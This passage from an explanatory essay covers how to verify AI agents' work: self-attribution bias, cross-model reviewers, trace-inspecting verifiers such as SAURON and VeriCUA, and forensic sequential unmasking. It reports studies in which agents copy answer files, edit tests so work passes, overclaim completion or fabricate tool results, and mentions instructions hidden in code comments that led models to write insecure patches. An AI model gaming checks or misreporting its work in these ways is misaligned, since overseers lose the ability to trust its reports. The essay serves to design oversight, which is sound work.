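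The bias also affected decisions. The researchers hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, and a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was attributed to the model itself. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

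Simply telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. In a new context, the researchers described the same insecure patch as the model's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. Average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

The study attributes the bias to implied authorship, which depends on where the patch sits and who really wrote it. In the biased conditions, the patch appeared in the model's own turn, directly after the request it answered. The bias was also strongest when the model rated work it had generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 that the conversation presented as Claude's own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Models therefore seem to recognize something in their own output, though the study does not identify what. Adding "you wrote this" to the user's message does not change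 the patch's position or content.

Moving the work into a new context can help a verifier a lot, but just deleting the author's name from its input probably won't do much. A developer who tests a self-checking agent only on other models' work could miss the problem completely.

These results may also explain why Song found so little difference between a fresh session and a single review in the original one. Separate sessions had planted the errors in Song's experiment, so the verifier in the original session was not judging mistakes it had made in that session. Song's specified prompts would also have placed the altered artifact in a new user message, where Khullar and colleagues found models most critical, although Song kept no record of the prompts actually sent. The experiment could therefore understate how much a fresh session helps with an executor's real mistakes. However, Khullar and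 colleagues used short exchanges with simple prompts, and the size of the bias at the end of a long agent run is unknown.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook their own errors because they don't know better or because they fail to use what they know. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge cannot explain why it misses the error in its own answer.

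Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. For example, a model with a blind spot of that size that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the error would do so in only 28.4% when the error was in its own answer. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

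Tsui also found an internal signal in two small models that differed depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting that signal toward the user's side made the models correct more of their "own" errors. This fits the finding that stated authorship matters less than position, because the signal tracked whose turn it was separately from the wording of the text. The result does not prove that the same signal causes the bias in ratings.

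The headline figure is a poor guide to current verifiers because reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, and because the test measured whether models corrected themselves without being asked to check. However, Khullar and colleagues still found a bias in reasoning models when they asked for a rating.

Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving the work out of the model's own turn therefore helped it catch some errors that it had the knowledge to correct, but it still missed about nine in ten.

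### Does a fresh session make independent errors?

That low figure suggests that the executor's model will often repeat its mistakes in a fresh session. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, with 37 open models and nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer under a new prompt, without the conversation that produced the answer, so even a model checking its own answers did so in a fresh session.

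To compare verifiers, the researchers defined verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy is the share of all proposed answers that are correct, and the verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a system keeps generating new answers until the verifier accepts one, its final accuracy approaches the verifier's precision. The gain, which is precision minus solver accuracy, is therefore the most the verifier can add in this way.

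In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 changes are wrong. A verifier that rejects 10% of the correct changes and misses 25% of the wrong ones accepts 72 correct changes and 5 wrong ones. Its precision is 93.5%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points over the original 80%. If the executor's explanation raises the verifier's miss rate to 60%, it accepts 12 wrong changes and the gain falls to 5.7 points. A verifier that accepted every change would be right 80% of the time but would have no gain.

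Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, such as smaller versions of themselves, and most from checking those of different families. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In the two families where the researchers could compare models before and after training in reasoning, the training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families.

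Similarity between the solver's and verifier's own solutions appears to explain part of the pattern. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured how similar the two models' lists were. The more similar they were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. This held even when the models came from different families, so using a verifier from another developer does not guarantee that it will solve the problem differently.

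A second check also finds less when the model has already checked its work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The older models gained more when they reviewed their own solutions.

The gains were also larger for Sudoku puzzles and mathematics problems than for questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, whereas checking an obscure fact requires knowing it. Checking the billing program is closer to the Sudoku case if the verifier can run it for a year of dates and does so.

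The models in this study were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and they answered short questions without tools. However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own developer. Kohli's nine judges also shared a tendency to see a contradiction between two sentences where there was none, which accounted for about half of their unanimous mistakes.

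Song's later experiment tested more directly whether changing the session changes which errors a verifier finds. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Repeated reviews by the same model under the same condition overlapped by 52% to 62%. Reviews in a fresh session overlapped with reviews in the original session by 59.9%, which is within that range. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped with reviews by other developers' models by 37% to 46%. Removing the conversation apparently left the model's blind spots in place, while using another model changed some of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because overlap can also be lower when one verifier finds more errors, so it does not directly measure independence.

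### Using a different model

A fresh session can also be combined with a different model. In one set of runs, Song found that one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%). Every verifier in this comparison saw only the finished work.

But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts for which Song had complete results, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using a better verifier rather than a different one. The mixed pair's reviews were also not fully independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so independent reviews would have found about 96 in total, rather than 82.

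Using a different model as the verifier can introduce new mistakes. In Song's classification, about 9% of the false findings by other developers' models reflected gaps in the verifier's knowledge, mostly claims that a real feature or tool associated with the original model did not exist. The best verifier also depended on the type of work. Claude had the highest F1 on code, but all the models from other developers did better than Claude on documents.

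A weaker verifier can make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewing model saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It then submitted either the original or a corrected version as the final program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

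| Author of the draft | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failed programs but broke 13 that had worked. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a moving median with one that failed. The design encouraged such damage because the reviewing model had to submit a program without first having to decide whether the draft needed any change. If a verifier could only accept or reject work, the same misjudgments might appear as false rejections.

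GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts by 12.9 percentage points without seeing how it had written them, so a fresh session of the same model can be worth using. Claude gained nothing from the same treatment. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already found most of the errors it could, since it spent more than twice as long on each first draft. This matches the pattern for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which checked their work as they went and so left little for a second review to find.

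A fresh session is an easy precaution against self-attribution bias, but it doesn't make the verifier more capable or give it knowledge the executor lacks. A strong model from another family is a better choice if one is available. If the only alternative is much weaker than the executor, a fresh session of the executor's own model may do less harm.

If the finished work leaves out evidence, changing the verifier's model cannot supply it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports faulty verification in 44 agent runs, some of which lacked a check on where a claimed fact had come from or on the actual state of the environment.

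## Giving the verifier the full record

Some requirements concern how the executor does the work, and the finished artifact may not show whether the executor met them. Suppose the clerk in the billing example had also told the executor not to open real customers' payment records. The new date function would look the same whether or not the executor obeyed, so a verifier could find out only from the trace.

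An outcome requirement concerns the result, such as correct invoice dates, while a process requirement limits how the executor may reach it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for a correct result that an agent reached by breaking a mandatory rule. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, found this often. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. The most common fault was acting without a necessary permission. Among runs that achieved every outcome, the share with a violation rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

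Not every broken rule matters. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 runs that had perfect outcome scores on a customer-service benchmark. But 449 of the 723 violations it recorded were for writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A verifier that enforces every such rule will reject a lot of useful work, so the developer has to decide which process requirements are worth enforcing.

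An executor can also cheat and still produce a perfect artifact. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an executor that had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word, and the reports passed. Only the trace showed that it had opened the file. Likewise, if an executor weakened a test and later restored it, the final state would not show the edit.

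### Relying on the executor's report

A verifier without the trace may have little evidence except the executor's own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

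The executor can misreport its work without intending to deceive. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool fails to return a value. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, they stated a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it. They reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly signaled it. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state made these fabrications about ten times rarer.

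Verifiers often believe such reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims it completed a task but the environment's state shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents designed to signal completion explicitly. AI judges missed many of these failures because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success.

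Missing evidence can have the same effect. In one of Shi, Sharma and colleagues' tests, the software that prepared a financial memo for an AI judge left out the charts. The judge noted that it could not verify the chart data but still marked those items correct.

But the AppWorld results also show that a trace can mislead. Some agents read a lot of data, changed nothing and then claimed success, and the judges took the long series of actions as a sign that the work was done. A verifier therefore needs a way to test what the trace appears to show.

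### How SAURON checks evidence

Sanayei and colleagues designed a verifier called SAURON to do this. In their main example, a user asks a personal assistant, "Track my February spending and update my house-fund report." The executor makes 19 tool calls and replies that it has updated the report. SAURON then has to decide whether the work meets each of 30 criteria, including these:

| Criterion | Evidence needed |
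|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | Final state |
| The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data the executor retrieved | Final state and trace |
| The executor consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total | Trace |

A small model first groups criteria likely to need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the task. The summary can suggest where to look, but SAURON doesn't use it as evidence. For each group, a model called the investigator then searches the state and the trace through read-only queries. The queries have output limits, such as 20 search matches or the first 6,000 characters of one event. In the example, the investigator finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data.

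The investigator submits each finding as a claim, with the type of evidence and its exact location. For example, it might claim that the stored goal is $20,000 and give that value's location in the budget data. A separate component then retrieves whatever is at that location. If the claim states an exact value, a program compares it with the stored one. If the claim needs interpretation, such as a claim that the report attributes overspending to one-off purchases, a separate model call checks whether the source supports it.

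This checker sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. This resembles blind verification, although the investigator still chooses which passage the checker reads. If SAURON cannot retrieve the source, or the source doesn't support the claim, the claim goes back to the investigator with a reason. In the example, the claim is that the executor emailed the report, and SAURON rejects it because it cannot find the cited source.

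The investigator can then propose to pass or fail the criterion, but either way it must cite at least one verified claim. Another check decides whether the cited claims are sufficient. The two different Amazon totals are enough to fail the second criterion. If the investigator runs out of time or queries, SAURON fails any undecided criterion and marks the evidence as missing. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the verified claims and their locations, so a developer can look up the two totals.

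### What the SAURON tests found

Sanayei and colleagues first compared SAURON with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant episodes. They calculated F1 for finding unmet criteria, which made up about 30% of the total. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON scored 0.96. The strongest rival, *Gandalf the Grader*, scored 0.92 and cost about 30% more to run. Gandalf inspects the final state and the executor's response but, by default, not the trace.

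On the 411 criteria about process, SAURON scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. Gandalf did well without the trace because some actions leave evidence in the final state and a verifier can infer others from the executor's response, though only if the response is truthful.

The researchers therefore built a second test from different episodes. For each pair, they altered a record to create a fault, for example by removing a tool call or adding a claim about something the executor never did, and matched it with a similar record without the fault. The test had 637 pairs covering 13 kinds of fault. The main score was the share of faults the verifier detected minus the share of sound records it misjudged.

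The researchers also gave the full trace to Gandalf and to Autorubric, which normally reads only the user's request and the executor's response. Agent-as-a-Judge, another rival, already had access to the trace.

| Verifier | Could inspect final state | Had the trace | Faults detected | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Yes | Yes | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with trace | No | Yes | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
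| Gandalf with trace | Yes | Yes | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

Access to the trace made a large difference to both Gandalf and Autorubric, but neither came close to SAURON. Gandalf is the more informative comparison because it could also inspect the state. For one kind of fault, the researchers changed a stored value so that it no longer matched what the executor had reported. Even with the trace, Gandalf scored −0.27 on these pairs, which means its false alarms outnumbered the faults it detected. SAURON scored 0.90. Autorubric scored −0.94, but it could not inspect the stored value.

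The results support distinguishing between seeing the record and accepting what the executor says about it. The account data in the trace show what the executor retrieved, but the verifier still has to check the executor's claim that it updated the report against the saved report.

It is less clear which part of SAURON makes it better at this. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and tested each version on a third set of 860 decisions. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, by far the largest effect. Giving the investigator the entire trace as input, instead of letting it search the trace, raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. Turning off the checks on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, although the investigator still had to cite a source that SAURON could retrieve.

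The separate checker therefore seems to explain only a small part of SAURON's accuracy on these tasks. SAURON's instructions may explain some of its advantage over Gandalf. They tell the investigator to look for conflicts between the trace and the state, and never to pass a criterion just because the executor says it did the work. Gandalf kept its standard instructions when the researchers gave it the trace.

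Sanayei and colleagues tested their own system, and all three sets of episodes came from one executor, Claude Opus 4.8, working as a personal assistant. They also tried SAURON on TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces from other agents doing research and software tasks, in which human annotators had marked real errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON located 73% of the marked errors in the research traces and 43% in the software traces, while the best rival located 55% and 24%. SAURON kept its lead, but the real errors were much harder to find than the inserted faults, which had a 97% detection rate.

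The researchers also did not test SAURON against an executor trained to exploit it. They warn that text the executor writes in a file or in the trace could still mislead the model-based checks. A verifier that searches the full record may also read the reasoning that a fresh session was meant to exclude.

Even with good evidence, a verifier can misread a criterion. SAURON disagreed with the human judgments on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about what the criterion meant. One criterion required a report to give a billing date of May 22, 2026. The annotators accepted a report that said "May 22", but SAURON did not.

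### Inspecting the environment directly

A trace may show that the executor tried to change something but not whether the change took effect. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the executor had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The verifier found nothing decisive in the executor's screenshots. It then opened the system menu, ran several commands and established that the task had failed. According to *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), such inspections raised the verifier's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.9% on a set of desktop tasks.

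In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 516 recorded attempts at search, data and office tasks. They restored the final environment of each data and office task for a judge to inspect with tools, and let judges on search tasks browse the web. Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains were largest for PowerPoint files and smallest for databases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them, so a stronger model can make up for some of the missing evidence. The study is useful support because its researchers did not help build SAURON.

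VeriCUA, the verifier that separates attested from asserted evidence, also inspects the machine after the executor has finished. It first looks at the relevant applications to learn where they store data, then writes a list of requirements. To check them, it can take screenshots, read files and query databases. It counts a requirement as met when lasting data, such as a saved file, confirms it, and as unmet when two separate checks contradict it. If neither happens, it gives no verdict.

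In one case, a user asked for one video, but the executor recorded three clips and reported success. Two other verifiers accepted the run. VeriCUA read the phone's media store and found the extra clips. Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports across phone, desktop and scientific software.

VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of the phone tasks when it could look only at the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. The number of false acceptances stayed at three. The 13.9% false acceptance rate on desktop tasks may overstate VeriCUA's errors, because Sun and colleagues judged that the benchmark's own grader had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs behind that figure.

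A verifier with access to a live machine could also change the thing it is checking. Clicking through a settings menu, for example, might switch "Do Not Disturb" on. VeriCUA reduces this risk by allowing the verifier only a fixed list of read commands and checking that the data it inspected did not change during verification.

However, VeriCUA's instructions tell it to write requirements only about the final state and to ignore how the executor got there. It would probably accept the copied financial reports and would not detect that an executor had opened customers' payment records. Inspecting the machine is therefore a good way to check outcomes, but a verifier still needs the trace when the executor's process matters.

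### Judging outcome and process separately

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give each run two scores. The outcome score records whether the user got what they asked for, and the process score records how well the executor worked. If an executor finds the right product but can't get past a login page, it fails on outcome but can still earn full marks for process. A single score would either reward a purchase that never happened or penalize the executor for an obstacle outside its control.

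Their verifier reads the full history of actions, but screenshots take precedence over the executor's claims. On two sets of web tasks with human labels, it accepted only 1% and 8% of failed runs, but it also rejected 32% and 31% of successful runs. That balance may suit a developer choosing training examples, but it would frustrate one who has to review every rejection.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) further limit the influence of the executor's account. One model writes the acceptance criteria from the task and basic information about the starting environment. It does not see the trace, the answer or the finished files, so the executor cannot narrow the goal to something easier, such as passing the tests it was given. Other models then run checks on the finished files. If the only evidence of success comes from the trace, the system leaves the result unverified.

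The researchers tested this on command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each. In 36 tasks, some attempts had worked and others had not. Their system ranked a working attempt first in 30 of these, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model but read only the transcripts. The scoring may have favored the new system because a working attempt that tied for first counted as a success, and the new system's few broad verdicts make ties more likely than the other verifier's numerical scores do. The transcript verifier reached about 28 with a different model.

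In two of the six tasks the new system got wrong, it approved a failed attempt after checking it against the state the executor had left behind. Rerunning the tests in the billing example would go wrong in the same way, because the executor had already edited the March test.

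## Releasing information to the verifier in stages

A verifier can read the whole record and still form its first opinion without the executor's account if it reads that account last. Forensic scientists developed this approach, called sequential unmasking, for material that an examiner needs but that can distort how the examiner interprets everything else. The known print that misled Green in the Mayfield case is one example. Similarly, Dror recommends that jurors hear an audio recording before they read its transcript, because reading the transcript first can influence what they hear.

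### Sequential unmasking for DNA

A DNA sample from a crime scene may come from several people, or contain so little material that the test misses part of it. The analyst has to decide which alleles (variants of a genetic marker) are really there. An analyst who already knows the suspect's alleles may settle a doubtful reading in favor of a match. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed the following order of work:

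1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, deciding which alleles are present, how many people contributed and how likely it is that the test missed something. The analyst then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
2. The analyst receives the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample anyway, such as the victim of an assault. With this profile accounted for, the analyst writes the list again for the unknown contributor.
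3. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit that list are in the population.
4. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks them against the list.

The analyst does the calculation before seeing the suspects' profiles because it determines how much a match is worth. Doing it afterwards would let the analyst adjust the list to fit the suspect and make the match look stronger than it is.

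A case manager, a qualified person who knows the facts of the case, controls the release, decides what to test and how, and keeps irrelevant facts from the analyst. Krane and colleagues recognized that a case manager might accidentally reveal information, and suggested that laboratories might eventually need a formal barrier between the two roles. They also pointed out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile whenever they search a database for an unknown offender.

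### Limits on changing a recorded judgment

The 2008 procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked after seeing the reference material, as long as they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues considered this too weak in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), because a documented change can still come from bias. But banning changes would also be a mistake, since a reference sample sometimes alerts an examiner to a real oversight.

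Their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), requires examiners to record how confident they are in each initial judgment, and it restricts later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis without deleting anything. It could also make the restriction depend on confidence, so that examiners can revise a doubtful judgment fairly easily, but changing a confident one either requires a blind review by another examiner or is forbidden. If many initial judgments are doubtful, several examiners can interpret the sample independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference.

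### Choosing the order

LSU suits comparisons, where one item is clearly the evidence and another is the reference. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded it to cover other expert decisions, such as a pathologist's finding on a cause of death. Their version, LSU-E, orders information by how strongly it pushes the examiner toward a particular conclusion (biasing power), how little its meaning depends on the reader's beliefs (objectivity), and how essential it is to the task (relevance).

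Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these properties into a worksheet. A case manager or examiner rates each item from 1 to 5, where high numbers mean more biasing, more subjective and less relevant. Items with high ratings come later or not at all. The article suggests these ratings, among others:

| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
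|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Comparison with a suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

When an item is useful but suggestive, as the database rankings are, a laboratory can split the work between two analysts. The first runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The second compares the prints in that random order and records a decision before seeing the rankings. The second analyst has to justify any change made after seeing them.

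The ratings are judgments informed by research, and they can conflict. A suspect's sample is essential, which is a reason to release it early, but also highly biasing, which is a reason to release it late. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would order the evidence in a fictional child abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript, which is the order Otgaar and colleagues derived from LSU-E. Some psychologists thought the recording was the most accurate evidence available, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. They were describing their own practice rather than applying LSU-E, but two people filling in the worksheet could disagree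 for the same reasons.

### Does staged release improve accuracy?

Most of the support for sequential unmasking is indirect. Many experiments show that irrelevant information can change an expert's judgment, so recording a judgment before seeing such information should help protect an examiner from its influence. But these experiments do not show how many errors the procedure prevents.

Critics raised this problem early. In reply to the 2008 proposal, Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, wrote that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new policy had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, found that several of the studies Krane and colleagues had cited had tested students. In one of these, neither the case information nor the known print had any effect. Ostrum wanted more research before laboratories changed their methods,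 in case the solution caused worse problems.

Krane and colleagues answered that some of those students were working examiners. In a 1984 study of forged checks, six trained participants received suggestive case information and handwriting from one suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that this suspect had signed the checks. Another six received handwriting from three suspects without the case information, and all six correctly eliminated all three. The result favors shielding examiners from such information, but the groups were tiny and differed in the number of suspects as well as the information they received. The study also did not test staged release, because the second group never received the case information.

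Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, came closer to a direct test. They used eye tracking to record how 85 document examiners compared questioned signatures with known ones under five methods of presentation, one of which they called sequential unmasking. Examiners looked at the signatures about three times as long under that method as when they saw the known signatures first. Accuracy also varied with the method, but this cannot be attributed to the order of presentation, because the sequential unmasking condition showed the questioned signature repeatedly, in several pairings with known signatures, and the signatures themselves differed between parts of the study. The researchers also did not give examiners a misleading story, so the study did not test whether the procedure guards against one.

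There is more direct evidence for another remedy, the fingerprint lineup, which places the suspect's print among prints from other people. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (Quigley-McBride, 2020) repeated and extended an earlier experiment in which lineups had neutralized the effect of context on novices. No comparable result for trained examiners supports the staged procedure.

### Cost and lost context

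Krane and colleagues claimed that sequential unmasking had "virtually no cost". The longer viewing times in the signature study suggest otherwise, at least where examiners have to look at the same item several times. Laboratories' experience is mixed. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes interviews with 56 directors and section heads from 11 agencies worldwide. Some dismissed procedures as impractical that other laboratories were already using. In some disciplines these procedures sped up the work, because examiners spent less time reading irrelevant details. A trial of a related protocol for bloodstains in New Zealand went well enough that the laboratory planned to extend it to other disciplines. This is good evidence that laboratories can manage the release of information, but we can learn little from it about accuracy.

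The disagreement over what counts as relevant is harder to resolve. Bloodstain analysts gave Thompson's team different answers on whether witness statements and pathology reports should affect their conclusions. Some thought their job was to infer how the blood landed where it did, and others thought it was to reconstruct the whole event. Thompson recommends keeping conclusions about the blood separate from conclusions about the event, so readers can tell which rest on the stains alone.

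The team also asked 46 bloodstain analysts to judge patterns with known causes. Investigative information and other scientific findings influenced the analysts, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. The worksheet rates the biasing power of another examiner's decision at 4, so even its better-supported ratings may not hold in every discipline.

Withholding the wrong item can ruin an examination. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a letter to the journal that published LSU-E, discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that an investigation of a death in custody should start with the circumstances of the death, and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist at any point. The equivalent mistake in the billing case would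 be to withhold the company's billing rules from the verifier because they might influence it.

Freeman and Strömmer suggest a way to find out which facts are merely biasing. The investigator imagines the same events with different people, such as a large man kneeling on a slight woman, and asks whether the conclusion would change. If it would, the people's identities are affecting a judgment that should depend on the restraint. With an AI verifier, a developer can actually run this comparison by keeping the work the same and changing what they tell the verifier about the work's author.

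### An experiment with AI judges

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with judges of written summaries. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better one or declared a tie. In most of the trials, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program that copies sentences from the document. The researchers kept the summaries the same and used five conditions:

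- no labels
- the true labels
- the true labels swapped
- credible-looking labels that carried no information
- swapped labels first, then the true ones after the judge had given a verdict

They compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on those four criteria, with quotations from the texts, before it gave any score or verdict. The notes were then locked, and the judge had to base first its scores and then its ranking on them alone.

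The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict after the researchers replaced the swapped labels with the true ones.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Locking the evidence made a large difference, but asking the judges to consider criteria made almost none. The researchers also tried padding one summary with redundant text or rewriting it in a more confident tone. When the judges gave their verdicts directly, these changes shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of the verdicts toward the altered summary. The shift was 8 to 14 points when the judges considered the criteria first, and at most 2 points when they locked their evidence. Executors' reports may also be long and confident,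 and a checklist could make a verifier more vulnerable to them if the verifier can fill it in to suit an impression it has already formed.

The experiment measured how consistent the judges were, not how often they were right. With locked evidence and no labels, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the pairs with equal content, while judges giving direct verdicts almost never did. A tie was correct for these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also be perfectly consistent, and useless for finding a faulty billing function.

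The high reversal rates are also hard to interpret. Judges giving direct verdicts barely moved toward the summary that the swapped labels favored, so the labels alone may not explain why about four in five verdicts changed later. Some judges might have changed their answers only because they had to answer again. Tapwal and colleagues could have measured this by repeating the question with the labels unchanged, but they did not include that condition.

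The study also did not test the full forensic procedure. The prompt for the locked notes already included the labels, so the judge could see them while choosing quotations. Sequential unmasking prescribes revealing the labels only after a verdict, and no condition did this. The results support having a verifier commit to specific evidence before it scores the work, at least when small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) compare summaries. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and larger models reviewing code could behave differently.

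### A release schedule for the billing change

In the billing example, a small controlling program can act as the case manager. It holds all the material, gives the verifier one package at a time and saves each verdict where the verifier cannot edit it. The verifier states its confidence and cites the evidence for its verdict. A careful verifier might produce this record:

| Stage | Material released | Locked verdict |
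|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk's request, the billing rules, the original code and the new function without its comments | Reject, moderate confidence. February is correct, but later invoices seem to stay on the 28th. |
| 2 | Results of the verifier's own tests: a year of invoice dates, and the older tests from the copy saved before the work began | Reject, high confidence. The March invoice should go out on the 31st but goes out on the 28th, and the original March test fails. |
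| 3 | The trace, without the executor's reasoning | Reject, high confidence. The executor changed the expected date in the March test before rerunning it. |
| 4 | The executor's explanation and final report | Reject, high confidence. The explanation calls the March test out of date but cites no rule that would make it so. |

This order roughly follows LSU-E. The verifier must have the request and the rules, and its own test results leave little room for interpretation. It needs the trace to check how the executor worked, but a long series of actions can look like success, as it did to the judges on AppWorld. The explanation comes last because its purpose is to persuade.

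The verifier has to see the new function early, even though it reflects the executor's diagnosis. A stricter schedule would first release only the clerk's request and the billing rules, and have the verifier list the correct invoice dates before it sees any new code. That list would resemble the DNA analyst's list of alleles. A verifier that has already written "31 March" is less likely to accept 28 March just because the code makes it look reasonable.

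Developers can enforce the schedule more strictly with separate model sessions than a laboratory can with human examiners. A case manager may mention a confession by accident, and an examiner may have heard about the case on the news. A fresh session avoids both problems, and the controlling program can withhold the trace until it has saved the second verdict.

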